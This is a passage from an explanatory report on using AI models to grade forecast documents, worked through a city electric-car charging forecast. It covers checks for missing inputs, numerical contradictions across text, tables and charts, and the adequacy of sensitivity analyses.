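Finally, the rates changed a lot on real notes. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes from commercial products, 87 of which had a confirmed omission. The more expensive system flagged 52% of those 87 and 22% of the rest, while the single prompt flagged 85% and 44%. Some of the flags on the remaining notes may be correct, because real notes leave out more than the carefully repaired ones in the benchmark, and the earlier check may have missed some omissions. Anyone who uses such a grader should set its threshold on real documents of the kind it will review.

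### Where a forecast's list can come from

A forecast has no equivalent of the transcript that shows what a clinical note should contain, so the list of inputs the forecast should state has to come from another source.

For a numerical forecast, the list of required inputs can come from the formula. Fox and colleagues kept the note away from the model that listed the facts, and a similar precaution makes sense here. A model that has read the planners' table may copy their calculation, including its gap. It is better to tell the model only that the forecast predicts the electricity delivered by a city's public chargers, starting from the number of cars, and ask what else the calculation needs. The starting point matters because the same forecast can be made in other ways. A model that started from the number of chargers and their hours of use would list inputs that the planners never needed.

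The model may leave something out of its own list. The results in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) suggest that asking another model to complete the list is unlikely to solve this. In that paper, models reviewed lists of acceptable answers to a question. When a list lacked two answers, small models recovered them only 10–15% of the time. They also proposed about one wrong answer for every list that was already complete. A much stronger model suggested additions more often, but it flagged incomplete lists about as often as complete ones.

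Unlike those lists, a forecast has a result that can be recalculated from its stated inputs. If the inputs reproduce the forecast of 39.6 GWh, they probably include every number the planners used. If they give 131.8 GWh, a number is missing or somebody has made a mistake, and no model has to guess that something is wrong.

A formula won't show everything a reader needs to know, such as why the planners chose a growth rate of 25%. To find what is missing, the grader can use a disclosure standard, which lists what forecasters must tell readers. One example is the epidemic forecasting checklist by Pollett and colleagues, and there are others in finance.

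The SEC, the US securities regulator, adopted a disclosure rule in 2024 for mergers involving SPACs. A SPAC is a company with no business of its own that raises money from investors to merge with a private company. If the merger documents contain projections, they must disclose who prepared them and for what purpose, along with all material assumptions and any material factors that may affect those assumptions. They should also discuss any material growth and discount rates and the reasons for choosing them. They must also say whether the projections still reflect management's view.

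The SEC says the rule took effect on July 1, 2024, and CustomsMobile's *Projections in de-SPAC transactions* shows that it was still in the federal code in February 2026. The rule may change, because the SEC plans to reform the wider set of disclosure requirements that contains it, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb.

The SEC also has a general policy on projections in company filings. For example, it considers projections based on past results misleading unless the filing shows those results at least as prominently.

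Auditors have an international standard, ISAE 3400, for examining prospective financial information. It appears in the handbook of the IAASB (2021), the board that sets international auditing standards. *Engagements to examine and report on prospective financial information* (2023), a guide to such work, says auditors should consider the period covered and whether the assumptions are best estimates or hypothetical. The distinction between these two kinds of assumption is close to the one between a forecast and a "what if" projection.

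A grader can turn these requirements into presence checks on the electric-car document:

| What readers should be told | What the grader has to quote |
|---|---|
| Who made the forecast, and for what purpose | The name of the team and the decision it is for |
| The reason for each growth rate | The sentence that explains the choice of 25% |
| What could affect the assumptions | Something that could make growth faster or slower |
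| Past results | The number of electric cars in the years before 2025 |
| Best estimate or hypothetical | The sentence that says which of the two the 25% is |

The names of the inputs come from the formula, and the questions to ask about each one come from the standard. Copying the wording of the rules would be a mistake, because "Does the document disclose all material assumptions?" is just another way of asking whether anything is missing.

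A document can also disclose everything and still be wrong. The Australian standard from the AUASB treats the assumptions behind prospective information as a separate element and lets auditors give only "limited" assurance on them, a lower level than the "reasonable" assurance they can give on historical figures.

### A test on economic reports

The IMF has tested AI models on documents that are closer to forecasts than clinical notes are. Its economists regularly write a report on each member country, and other economists then review how well these reports cover the links between the financial system and the rest of the economy. In *How Effectively Can Current LLMs Analyze Macrofinancial Issues?*, Ganum and Atashbar (2026) gave this review task to several OpenAI models. The models answered 40 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a report covers financial risks from climate change, and rated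 the quality of the analysis from 1 to 4.

On the reports from 2024, the more advanced models agreed with the economists on 76–81% of the yes-or-no questions. Agreement was higher on factual questions (about 80%) than on open-ended ones (about 71%). Ganum and Atashbar don't report how often the models correctly identified a topic as absent. That rate could be lower than the overall agreement, as it was in the PRISMA study.

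Ganum and Atashbar counted a rating of 3 or more as high. By that cutoff, the models' ratings matched the economists' for 71–75% of the 2024 reports, and most of the errors were high ratings for reports that the economists had rated low. The published accuracy, precision and F1 score for OpenAI's o1 imply that it gave a high rating to roughly 45% of the reports that the economists had rated low, but missed fewer than 10% of those they had rated high.

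One reason may be that the models counted a brief mention as coverage. One question asked whether a report covered financial policies outside a set list. The models often answered yes because the report mentioned a topic such as payment systems or deposit insurance, while the economists answered no because they required a substantive discussion. On climate risk, GPT-4o sometimes accepted any remark about a country's exposure to climate change. The newer models were stricter about this, and when they disagreed with the economists, it was mostly because they wrongly answered no.

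Ganum and Atashbar found these problems by reading the explanations and report quotations they had asked the models to give for each answer. The models' confidence was less helpful, averaging 81–88% and falling only slightly on the open-ended questions, where the models were wrong more often. A person reviewing a grader's work should therefore read the quotation behind every "present" answer, not just those with low confidence.

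### Assumptions that the formula does not expose

If the planners add the 30% share to their table, the arithmetic gives 39.6 GWh and there are no missing inputs left to find. But the forecast still contains structural assumptions, which are about the form of the calculation rather than its numbers.

One of these is the shape of the growth curve. If growth fell by five percentage points a year, from 25% in the first year to 5% in the fifth, instead of holding steady, the city would have about 39,850 electric cars in 2030 and would need only 25.8 GWh of public charging. A grader that rebuilds the planners' calculation will not discover this, because the formula it uses has the same constant growth built in.

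An omitted cause is just as hard to see. Leaving out drivers from outside the city has the same effect as including a term for them and setting it to zero. The planners also don't allow for cars becoming more efficient, which amounts to multiplying by 1. Adding zero or multiplying by 1 doesn't change the result, so the grader has no discrepancy to investigate.

The grader can find some of these assumptions by asking a few fixed questions about every line of the formula. Does the document state whether and how this value will change before 2030? Does it state who or what the total leaves out? These are still presence checks, and they would flag the constant growth, the unchanging energy use and the missing visitors.

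Listing every cause the planners might have overlooked is much harder. Petrol prices, subsidies, a new tram line and the cost of charging at home could all matter, and a model can keep adding to the list indefinitely. The results in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* suggest that a model could propose plenty of additions and still miss the important one.

The grader can narrow the list by roughly estimating whether each omitted cause could plausibly use up the planned network's 5.4 GWh of spare capacity. Visitors might, since that is only about 14% of the forecast. The grader should ask the planners why they left visitors out, because they may have had a good reason, such as a separate network of chargers on the main roads into the city.

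## Finding contradictions between text, tables and charts

Once a grader has listed a forecast's inputs, it can check whether each one has the same value everywhere in the document. Forecasters often write the summary, tables and charts at different times, so they may change a number in one and not update the others. *Document-Level Tabular Numerical Cross-Checking* (Pang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) estimates that more than 20% of the numerical facts in company disclosure documents appear more than once.

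The electric-car document contains a contradiction. The number of electric cars grows by 22% a year in the summary and by 25% a year in the table.

### Extracting, matching, comparing and recomputing

A grader can look for contradictions between numbers in four steps:

1. Extract every number, along with its unit, the period it covers, its scope (what it includes) and its place in the document.
2. Match the numbers that describe the same quantity.
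3. Compare the matched numbers, allowing for rounding.
4. Recompute every total, percentage and growth rate for which the document gives enough figures.

For the growth of the city's electric cars, the extracted list looks like this:

| Number | Quantity | Period | Scope | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | Electric cars | 2025 | The city | Table |
| 22% a year | Growth in electric cars | 2025–2030 | The city | Summary |
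| 25% a year | Growth in electric cars | 2025–2030 | The city | Table |
| 61,035 | Electric cars | 2030 | The city | Table |

The two growth rates have the same quantity, period and scope, so they should be equal. Recomputing the number of cars in 2030 shows which rate the planners used in the table:

- 20,000 × 1.22⁵ = 54,054
- 20,000 × 1.25⁵ = 61,035

The grader can also work out how much the contradiction matters. If drivers get 30% of their electricity from public chargers, growth of 22% would reduce the forecast from 39.6 GWh to 35.0 GWh. The planned 45 GWh network would be large enough either way, but the lower forecast would almost double its spare capacity.

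Recomputing can also expose a mistake in a number that appears only once. In an example from He and colleagues, a company puts annual demand for hip joint systems at 285,995 and splits it into three types: 102,264, 173,303 and 1,042. These add up to only 276,609. The last figure is missing its final digit and should be 10,428.

Letting a program do this arithmetic is safer. To screen the calculation errors for their benchmark, He and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write the formula that connected the numbers, not to judge whether they were wrong. A grader can do the same and pass the formula to a code interpreter. A code interpreter also helped Claude Code find more numerical errors in the astrophysics papers.

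If a grader copies a number from the wrong row of a table, it may report a contradiction that doesn't exist. A prompt in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) guards against this by telling a model to check that each copied value exists in the table and belongs to the right row and column.

Skepthical, the reviewing system built by Zubeldia and colleagues, has stricter safeguards. Two models from different companies separately list the numerical statements in a paper and must quote at least eight consecutive words, including the number, for each one. A program keeps a statement only if the two models agree on the passage, the number and the kind of check it needs. Another model then reads the quoted passage, without seeing the first two models' answer, and reports the number printed there. Ordinary code does the arithmetic only if this number matches too.

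The code can run eleven kinds of check, such as whether a table's rows and columns add up, whether percentages sum to 100, and whether a number in the abstract matches the body. None of them tests compound growth, so a version of this design for forecasts should include that check.

The safeguards don't help with statements that the models never select for checking. In the astrophysics test, Skepthical's reviews identified 36 of the 45 planted numerical errors. The section from the number-checking module contained 27 of these, and the other nine appeared elsewhere in the reviews. The errors the module missed were in statements it had not selected. (Claude traced the errors to the modules in a single pass.) A forecast grader should therefore also read the whole document for contradictions after the program finishes its checks.

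### Differences that are not errors

A printed number usually stands for a range. For example, 39.6 GWh could be anything from 39.55 to 39.65 GWh. Suppose an appendix to the electric-car document gives the cars' electricity use in 2030 as 131.8 GWh, with 30% of it coming from public chargers. Multiplying the two gives 39.54 GWh, which rounds to 39.5, while the forecast is 39.6. This difference is not a mistake, because the planners multiplied the unrounded figures and got 39.551 GWh, which rounds to 39.6.

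The grader can avoid a false alarm by repeating the calculation with the lowest and highest values that each printed number could stand for. The 131.8 GWh could be between 131.75 and 131.85, which puts the public share between 39.525 and 39.555 GWh. The printed 39.6 could be as low as 39.55, so rounding could explain the difference.

Rounding matters more when growth compounds. If the planners rounded their growth rate to a whole percentage, the two rates are compatible with these numbers of cars in 2030:

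| Printed growth rate | Range it could stand for | Cars in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 21.5% to 22.5% | 52,956 to 55,171 |
| 25% | 24.5% to 25.5% | 59,824 to 62,266 |

The ranges are too far apart for rounding to explain the contradiction between the summary and the table. The second row also shows why a fixed tolerance, such as 1%, works badly. A 1% tolerance would flag a forecast of 62,000 cars as inconsistent with 25% growth, though rounding could explain the difference. It would also miss the contradiction between 61,350 cars in the text and 61,035 in the table, which should be exact copies of the same result.

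Differences in units and scale can also hide a match. *Towards automating Numerical Consistency Checks in Financial Reports* (2022) gives the example of a table that lists EUR 73,800,962.67 and a text that gives the same amount as EUR 73.8 million. Words can stand for numbers too. "The number of electric cars will triple" agrees with the planners' table, where the number rises by a factor of 3.05.

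Two numbers can also differ because they measure different things. Here are some pairs that might appear in the electric-car document:

| Figures | Explanation | Contradiction? |
|---|---|---|
| 61,035 cars and "about 61,000 cars" | Rounding | No |
| 131.8 GWh and 39.6 GWh of charging in 2030 | All charging, and public charging only | No |
| Growth of 205% and growth of 25% | Over five years, and each year | No |
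| 61,035 electric cars and 66,000 electric vehicles in 2030 | The larger number includes vans | No |
| Growth of 22% a year and 25% a year | Same cars, same years | Yes |

A grader could easily misjudge the growth rates in the third row. If it ignored compounding, it would divide 205% by five, get 41% a year, and report a serious contradiction between two correct numbers.

Differences like these are common when information comes from several sources. *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes a system that compares values in tables with those in other sources, including knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts. Where there was a value to compare, it did not fully agree with the table in 61.4% of cases. In 22.7% of cases, the difference had an identifiable explanation, such as a more precise number or a different date. Mismatches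 should be much less common within a single forecast, but many of them could have similarly innocent explanations.

A grader can make its flags more useful by stating what kind of difference it found. *Diagnosing Fine-Grained Inconsistency Classification in Financial Disclosure Text* (2026) sorts inconsistencies into eleven types, with separate types for numerical, unit, time and scope problems. If the electric-car document gave 61,035 cars on one page and 66,000 vehicles on another without mentioning vans, a reader couldn't tell whether both numbers were correct. The right flag would be "possible difference in scope", with a request for a definition.

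### Why matching is harder than comparing

Comparing two numbers takes one line of code, but finding which numbers to compare is much more work, because a document with *n* numbers contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. A person could go through the 190 pairs from 20 numbers in an afternoon, but a long report with 2,000 numbers has 1,999,000 pairs.

Matching numbers by equal value misses contradictions, because those are numbers that should be equal and are not. It also pairs unrelated numbers that happen to be equal, such as the 12,000 km that the average car drives in a year and a plan for 12,000 parking spaces. *Towards automating Numerical Consistency Checks in Financial Reports* reports both problems with using equal values to label training examples. The trained system, KPI-Check, ignores the numbers' values and matches them by the words around them.

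Researchers call this task numerical semantic matching. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) illustrates it with the annual report of the mining company BHP, in which two passages state how many of its own shares the company held at the end of the 2024 financial year. To match them, a reader has to recognise that both refer to the same company, date and kind of share, even if the wording differs.

Pang and colleagues built a system called CoFiTCheck that does this for all the tables in a document. It first makes a quick selection of pairs that might match and then examines each of them closely:

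1. A small language model reads each table, together with the chapter title and some of the nearby text. It turns every number into an *embedding*, a list of values that represents what the number means in its context. Numbers with similar meanings should get similar embeddings.
2. A program keeps only the pairs whose embeddings are similar enough and discards the rest.
3. A larger model, which Pang and colleagues trained for this task, reads the two tables behind each remaining pair and decides whether the numbers describe the same fact.
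4. A simple rule can then compare the matched numbers and report any that differ.

In the third step, CoFiTCheck replaces all the numbers in the tables with placeholders. Otherwise the model could match numbers just because they are equal, and would then reject the pairs whose numbers contradict each other.

Pang and colleagues tested CoFiTCheck on Chinese share prospectuses, auditors' reports and annual reports. The auditors' reports contained 8,825 numbers on average, which gives about 39 million possible pairs of numbers, but only about 1,130 pairs in a typical report described the same fact. CoFiTCheck's F1 score for finding such pairs was 87% on auditors' reports, 90% on prospectuses and 91% on annual reports. It took 40.8 seconds per document on four consumer graphics cards. Without the quick selection, the larger model would have needed an estimated 12.9 days.

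These scores measure how well CoFiTCheck matches numbers, not how many contradictions it finds. On the auditors' reports, its detection rate and precision were both about 87%. It therefore missed about 150 real matches in a typical report and would miss any contradictions in them. It also made about 150 false matches, each of which would cause a false alarm if the two numbers differed.

Training made a large difference. On a sample of 1,000 pairs, a trained model with only half a billion parameters had an F1 score of 87%, compared with 77% for OpenAI's o1 and 63% for GPT-4o. Newer general models would probably do better than these two. An earlier system, AutoCheck, was less accurate than CoFiTCheck, but Pang and colleagues report that it still cut auditors' working hours by 52–68%, so imperfect matching can be useful.

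Few forecasting teams will train their own model, and most don't need to compare every number with every other. The formula from the search for missing inputs already lists the quantities that determine the result. If there are ten, comparing each of 2,000 numbers with that list takes 20,000 comparisons instead of two million. In practice, the grader can search the document for every mention of each quantity and record the values. This method would miss a contradiction between two figures for a quantity outside the formula, such as the city's population, but that contradiction would not change the forecast.

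### How many contradictions AI graders find

He and colleagues' benchmark of financial documents, FinED-Bench, divides its errors into three groups. General errors include impossible dates and missing numbers. Domain errors include misused financial terms and wrong units. Reasoning errors include contradictions and miscalculations. The human reviewers were two second-year finance students, who read a sample of 100 documents. The F1 scores were:

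| Kind of error | GPT-4o | Finance students |
|---|---|---|
| General | 52% | 70% |
| Financial domain | 47% | 59% |
| Reasoning | 38% | 58% |
| All errors | 48% | 64% |

GPT-4o did worse on numerical errors than the reasoning score suggests. It found 60% of the cases where a document gave two values for one quantity, but fewer than 10% of its flags for this type of error were right. It found 22% of calculation errors, and about 6% of its flags for them were right. GPT-4o had to name the right type of error, but even allowing for that, someone who relied on these flags would have spent most of their time on false alarms.

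The best model's F1 score was about 60% on industry research reports, which are short. On prospectuses, which are much longer, no model scored above 15% for stock market listings or 10% for bonds. Most of the models also did worst on errors in the middle of a document. For example, Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 23% on errors at the beginning, 13% in the middle and 21% at the end. A forecast's assumptions are often in the middle too, between a summary and conclusions that repeat the main results.

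Letting a model reason before answering helped considerably. Qwen3-14B's F1 score for reasoning errors rose from 17% to 29%. This makes sense, since a model can hardly detect that two numbers far apart in a document are inconsistent without comparing them.

Those models are old, but He and colleagues also tested GPT-5 on a smaller English set of 56 documents with 198 errors. GPT-5 found half the errors and had an F1 score of 53%. Newer models have since replaced it too.

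The best recent evidence comes from Zubeldia and colleagues, who tested later models on numerical errors in scientific papers. With the 471-word instructions, the detection rates for these errors were:

| Grader | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29% | 64% |

Better models are probably not the only reason for the improvement over FinED-Bench. No paper was longer than 20 pages, and a model got credit for finding an error even if it gave the error the wrong label. Even so, a good current model can apparently find most of the numerical contradictions in a document of moderate length.

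Small differences are harder to find than large ones, at least without detailed instructions. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 only the one-sentence request, it found every blatant numerical error, such as "140 dwarf galaxies" in the abstract of a paper about 14. But it found only 42% of the subtle ones in astrophysics and 47% in machine learning. In one of the subtle errors, a constant was 370 in one section and 360 in the others. In between were errors such as a calculation that took 13 hours and then, after a 200-fold speed-up, 6 minutes. (It should have taken about 4.)

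Anyone who tests a grader with planted contradictions should therefore plant both large and small ones and report the results separately. *FinVerBench* (2026) does this with real company filings, changing numbers by known amounts and including unchanged filings to measure false alarms. For the electric-car document, a tester could change 61,035 in the text to 61,053, then 63,000, then 610,350.

Contradictions in words can be harder to find than small slips. Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors such as a methods section that disagreed with the results, or a mention of evidence that did not exist. The capable systems found 41% of these errors in astrophysics, compared with 54% of typos and similar slips. A forecast might similarly exclude vans in its methods section but draw a conclusion about "all electric vehicles". A grader that extracts the numbers will miss this unless it also records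 what each number covers.

A grader may also stop after finding the most obvious contradiction. To address this, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, asked a model to quote the inconsistent sentences, deleted those sentences and asked again, until the model returned no more. They then asked it to remove weak findings. With both GPT-4o and a Llama model, this method identified the inconsistent sentences better than other ways of prompting, but it was not clearly better at deciding whether a document contained any inconsistency.

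Deleting sentences is riskier in a forecast, because one number may contradict several other parts of the document. If the grader deleted a table's growth rate after the first round, it could no longer detect that the rate also disagrees with a chart. It would be safer to leave the document intact, give the grader a list of the contradictions it has already found and ask for any others.

When an AI grader flags a contradiction, it should quote both conflicting passages. A reader can check a flag like "The summary has 22% a year on page 2, and the table has 25% a year on page 14" in a minute.

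### Reading charts

AI graders seem to do worst on charts. *When Figures Disagree with Text* (2026) examined 1,445 AI reviews of papers in which a figure contradicted the text. Of these reviews, 60.6% mentioned the flawed figure, but only 3.3% identified the contradiction. The study found no clear evidence that the reviews mentioned the flawed figure more often than a sound one nearby, which suggests that the models usually described figures without checking them against the text. Some extra help improved the results, but about four in five reviews still missed the contradiction. The true detection rates may be even lower, because an audit found the scoring lenient.

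Adding figures can make a grader worse at finding contradictions elsewhere in a paper. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, the open model Pixtral-Large found 36% of numerical contradictions when it received only the text of a paper, but 20% when it received the figures as well. The other model, Qwen2.5-VL, found almost none in either case. When the researchers told Pixtral-Large to verify the content, its overall detection rate was the same with and without figures. Both models are old, so the size of the effect may differ in newer ones.

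A sensible precaution is to separate reading the chart from checking it. The grader first turns the chart into a table, with a value and a margin of error for each year, and a program then compares that table with the rest of the document. If the forecasters can provide the data behind the chart, the grader doesn't have to read the chart.

Suppose the planners' document includes a line chart of the number of electric cars. The line starts at 20,000 in 2025 and ends at 61,035 in 2030, just like the table, but it is straight. It therefore shows about 36,400 electric cars in 2027, while growth of 25% a year gives only 31,250. A grader that compares only the start and the end will miss this contradiction, so it should read at least one point in between. It should also check the units on the axes and whether the vertical axis starts at zero.

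Nobody can read values from a chart very precisely. If the gridlines are 10,000 cars apart, a careful reader can tell 54,000 from 61,000 but not 61,035 from 61,350. A person should probably check any chart that supports the main conclusion, because this takes only a few minutes and the published results for AI graders are poor.

### Which figure is wrong

A contradiction shows that at least one figure is wrong, but often not which one. In the electric-car document, the table's 25% growth rate seems more likely to be correct, because the count of 61,035 cars and the forecast of 39.6 GWh are both consistent with it and only one figure conflicts with it.

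But the three numbers are not independent, because the planners calculated the car count and the forecast from the growth rate. They may have lowered the rate to 22% last week and updated only the summary, in which case the summary is right and the other three numbers are out of date. A grader that went with the majority would then choose the wrong figure. For the same reason, a document without contradictions can still be wrong throughout, for example if every later figure depends on a miscopied car count.

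Recalculating growth from a table can be misleading because the table itself may contain the error. In an example from FinED-Bench, the text gives passenger growth of 10.9% and the table 5.7%. The table lists 4.085 billion passengers in 2024 and 3.865 billion in 2023, which is growth of 5.7%. But if two digits were swapped and the 2023 figure should be 3.685 billion, growth was 10.9%, as in the text. Only the source of the 2023 figure could show whether the text or the table is wrong.

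The grader should therefore report a contradiction without correcting it. A useful flag for the city's planners would quote both growth rates, with page numbers, and give the forecast under each (39.6 GWh and 35.0 GWh). The planners can then check their spreadsheet to see which rate they meant to use.

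## Checking whether the sensitivity analysis is missing or too narrow

The planned 45 GWh network would be large enough under both of the planners' growth rates, but without a sensitivity analysis, readers can't tell whether that would still hold if other assumptions changed. A grader can catch this omission by checking whether an analysis is there. Judging whether an existing analysis is good enough is harder, and most published tests of AI graders measure only the easier task.

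### Types of sensitivity analysis

In a *one-at-a-time analysis*, the forecaster changes one input, holds the others fixed and records the result. If the number of electric cars grew by 27% a year instead of 25%, the city would need 42.8 GWh of public charging. If drivers got 33% of their electricity from public chargers instead of the 30% that the planners' figures imply, it would need 43.5 GWh.

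A *scenario analysis* changes several things together to describe one possible future. For example, if many people who live in flats switched to electric cars, growth could rise to 28% and the public share to 35%, and the city would then need 52.0 GWh. Scenarios can also test structural assumptions, such as the shape of the growth curve. Forecasters usually try only a few of these because each one takes work to program, as Rawlinson, Vinand and colleagues note in *Transforming the Assessment of Uncertainty in Health Economic Models Using Generative AI*.

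A *probabilistic analysis* starts with a range for each input and an estimate of how likely each value in that range is. A program picks a random value for every input, calculates the forecast, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of runs above 45 GWh is the estimated chance that the network will be too small.

A *variance-based analysis* works out how much of the spread in those results comes from each input. The usual measure is the first-order Sobol index:

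Sᵢ = V(E(y | xᵢ)) ÷ V(y)

Here y is the forecast, xᵢ is one of the inputs, E is an average and V is the variance, a measure of spread. To calculate the index for the public share, a program fixes the share at one value, lets the other inputs vary and averages the forecasts, then repeats this for every other possible value of the share. The index is the variance of those averages divided by the variance of all the forecasts.

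*Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) explains the index as the fraction of the variance that would disappear, on average, if somebody could fix that input. This assumes that the inputs are independent. Suppose growth could be anywhere from 23% to 27% and the public share from 27% to 33%, with all values equally likely and the other inputs fixed. The index is then 0.61 for the share and 0.39 for growth, so the planners would gain more from better data on where people charge.

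Forecasters don't use the terms "sensitivity analysis" and "uncertainty analysis" consistently. Saltelli and colleagues use "sensitivity analysis" only for work that traces uncertainty back to the inputs, and "uncertainty analysis" for measuring the total uncertainty. Of the 280 papers in their review, 24 contained only an uncertainty analysis. A grader should therefore record which inputs the forecasters changed and how the result changed, whatever the section is called.

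### Five questions for the grader

The grader can ask these questions in order:

1. Does the document contain a sensitivity analysis?
2. Does the analysis vary the inputs that could change the conclusion?
3. Does the document justify the range for each input?
4. Does the analysis vary inputs together?
5. Does the conclusion survive?

For the first question, the grader should have to quote a recalculated result from the document. Otherwise it might accept a sentence like "the forecast is sensitive to growth", which reports no analysis. The grader can also answer the fourth question from the document. The second and fifth require the forecast's formula, and the third often requires outside evidence.

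Health economists use a similar list, the Drummond checklist, to review studies of whether a treatment is worth its cost. Kim, Vervoot and colleagues (2020) reprint its 35 items in *Cost-effectiveness of neonatal surgery for congenital anomalies*, the plan for a review of such studies. Three items cover whether a study describes its approach to sensitivity analysis, justifies its choice of variables and justifies their ranges. Another covers whether the conclusions follow from the data. No item covers whether the study varied inputs together, so a grader that copies the checklist would not check this.

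A "no" to the first question doesn't have to end the check. Once the grader has the formula, it can run an analysis itself.

### Finding where the conclusion fails

The planners' conclusion is that a 45 GWh network is enough. The most useful calculation is therefore a *break-even calculation*, which finds the value of each input at which demand would reach exactly 45 GWh. For the public share:

- 131.8 GWh × share = 45 GWh
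- share = 45 ÷ 131.8 = 34.1%

For growth, the grader keeps the share at 30% and solves for the rate:

- 20,000 × (1 + growth)⁵ × 12,000 km × 0.18 kWh per km × 0.30 = 45 GWh
- (1 + growth)⁵ = 3.472
- growth = 28.3% a year

The same method works for all five inputs:

| Input | Value in the forecast | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Electric cars in 2025 | 20,000 | 22,756 |
| Growth | 25% a year | 28.3% a year |
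| Distance per car | 12,000 km a year | 13,653 km a year |
| Energy per km | 0.18 kWh | 0.205 kWh |
| Share of charging done at public chargers | 30% | 34.1% |

These values help to answer the second question, because the inputs that matter most are those that could plausibly reach their break-even value. The planners could have varied only the energy used per kilometre, by 10% in each direction, and reported that demand never exceeded 43.5 GWh. That analysis would pass a check for whether a sensitivity analysis is present, but it would not test growth or the public share. The planners could hardly have tested the share openly, because they never stated it.

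A grader can also use break-even values to tell which other faults are urgent. If the true number of cars in 2025 is above 22,756, that error alone would overturn the conclusion. A smaller error could still overturn it when combined with something else.

A break-even calculation needs no ranges, so it is a good first step for a grader that knows little about the field, but it does need a clear threshold. If a forecast document doesn't include the decision that depends on its number, the grader can report how much the result moves but not whether that matters. Saltelli and colleagues recommend aiming a sensitivity analysis at the question the model is meant to answer, since a model can have many outputs and each may depend on different inputs.

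### Changing inputs together

Neither a 33% share nor 27% growth takes demand above 45 GWh by itself, but the two together do. This table shows the forecast in GWh for nine combinations:

| | 27% share | 30% share | 33% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% growth | 32.8 | 36.5 | 40.1 |
| 25% growth | 35.6 | 39.6 | 43.5 |
| 27% growth | 38.5 | 42.8 | 47.1 |

A one-at-a-time analysis covers only the middle row and the middle column. All five of those forecasts are below 45 GWh, so the planners could honestly report that they had tested both inputs and that the network was large enough each time. The only forecast above the limit is in a corner of the table.

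Saltelli and colleagues consider this a basic flaw of one-at-a-time analysis and illustrate it with geometry. With three inputs, the possible combinations form a cube with the original forecast at its centre. Changing one input at a time moves the forecast from the centre towards the faces but never into the corners. Every combination tested this way lies inside a sphere that touches the faces and fills about half of the cube. With more inputs, the sphere fills a smaller share of the possible combinations, about 16% for the five inputs of the electric-car forecast and 0.25% for ten inputs.

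A review of 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields examined how common the problem is. About 34% changed one input at a time, and 41% used a method that moves inputs together. The rest had an unclear method or no sensitivity analysis. How many papers count as failures depends on how the unclear cases are classified. The share is 42% in the review's abstract, but in its conclusions it is over 20% on the most generous reading and up to 65% on the strictest.

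The geometric argument is limited because an unexplored combination matters only if it is plausible and would change the decision. Three of the four corners in the table above are harmless. Saltelli and colleagues also accept that one-at-a-time analysis is adequate for a linear model, in which a given change to an input always has the same effect. The electric-car formula is nearly linear over these ranges. The higher share adds 4.0 GWh and the faster growth adds 3.3 GWh. Adding both to the original forecast gives 46.8 GWh, compared with the correct figure of 47.1 GWh. A reader of the planners' one-at-a-time results could therefore have spotted the danger by adding the two increases to the forecast.

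There are also good reasons to prefer simple analyses. When only one input has changed, anyone can see what caused the change in the result, whereas a table of Sobol indices means little to most city councillors. Hill, Kavetski and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Use of Computationally Frugal Model Analysis Methods*, point out that simple methods often need only a few dozen runs of a model, while more demanding methods can need tens of thousands. If a groundwater simulation takes an hour to run, a simple analysis would take a day or two on a single computer, and a demanding one could take more than a year. They suggest using the simple methods by default and switching to the demanding ones when quick checks show that the simple ones are unreliable.

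Computing time isn't a concern for a forecast like the city's, because a computer can recalculate the formula 10,000 times in less than a second. Readability is still a concern, but a table with nine cells is easy to read and includes the corners. A grader could therefore ask for a table like this for the two inputs that matter most. For a slow simulation, the grader could first add up the separate effects, as above, and request a fuller analysis only if the total comes close to the limit.

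With a code interpreter, the grader can produce the table itself:

1. Put the stated and recovered inputs into the formula and confirm that it gives the published forecast.
2. Calculate the break-even value of each input.
3. Recalculate the forecast for every combination of low and high values.
4. List the combinations that reverse the conclusion, starting with those closest to the original inputs.

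Each of the five inputs has a low and a high value, which gives 32 combinations. If the first step fails, the grader should stop, because analyzing the wrong formula would be worse than doing no analysis.

### The ranges need evidence

The third step requires a low and a high value for each input, and the formula can't supply them. The ranges used so far are invented, and they have a large effect on the result. The table shows what a probabilistic analysis would give with two different sets, if all values in a range are equally likely:

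| Growth | Public share | Chance that demand exceeds 45 GWh | Sobol index for growth | Sobol index for the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23–27% | 27–33% | 4% | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 20–30% | 25–35% | 20% | 0.59 | 0.41 |

The wider ranges make the estimated probability that the network is too small about five times as high, and they change which input matters most. A grader that made up its own ranges could therefore produce a probability that looks precise but isn't based on evidence.

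Forecasters often choose ranges by convention. *Cost-effectiveness of biomarker-directed toripalimab plus chemotherapy for previously untreated extensive-stage small-cell lung-cancer*, for instance, uses an input's 95% confidence interval if there is one and otherwise varies the input by 25% in each direction. A convention makes it harder to pick a flattering range for each input, but it doesn't reflect how uncertain the input is. The range can also depend on how the forecaster writes the number. Varying the planners' 25% growth rate by a quarter gives growth of about 19% to 31% a year, while varying the equivalent yearly growth factor of 1.25 by a quarter gives anything from a 6% decline to 56% growth.

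A range based on data is better, but it may still be too narrow. Suppose the planners got their 30% from a random sample of 400 charging sessions, all of about the same size. Sampling error alone would then give a range of 25.5% to 34.5%, which already includes the break-even value of 34.1%. The sample also describes the present, so it can't show how far the share might move by 2030.

Inputs may also be connected. If electric cars spread quickly, more of the new owners may live in flats without their own charger, so growth and the public share could rise together. With the narrower ranges, the chance of exceeding 45 GWh would rise from 4% to about 13% if the two always moved in step. An analysis that draws them independently would miss this, and a grader should ask whether the forecasters considered it.

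Some forecasters have a motive for choosing narrow ranges. Saltelli and colleagues mention that an honest analysis can produce an inconveniently wide result, such as a project that might make either a large profit or a large loss. This can tempt modellers to adjust the uncertainty in the inputs until the result looks better. A range can also be too narrow without that motive, and the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of AI progress, contains an example.

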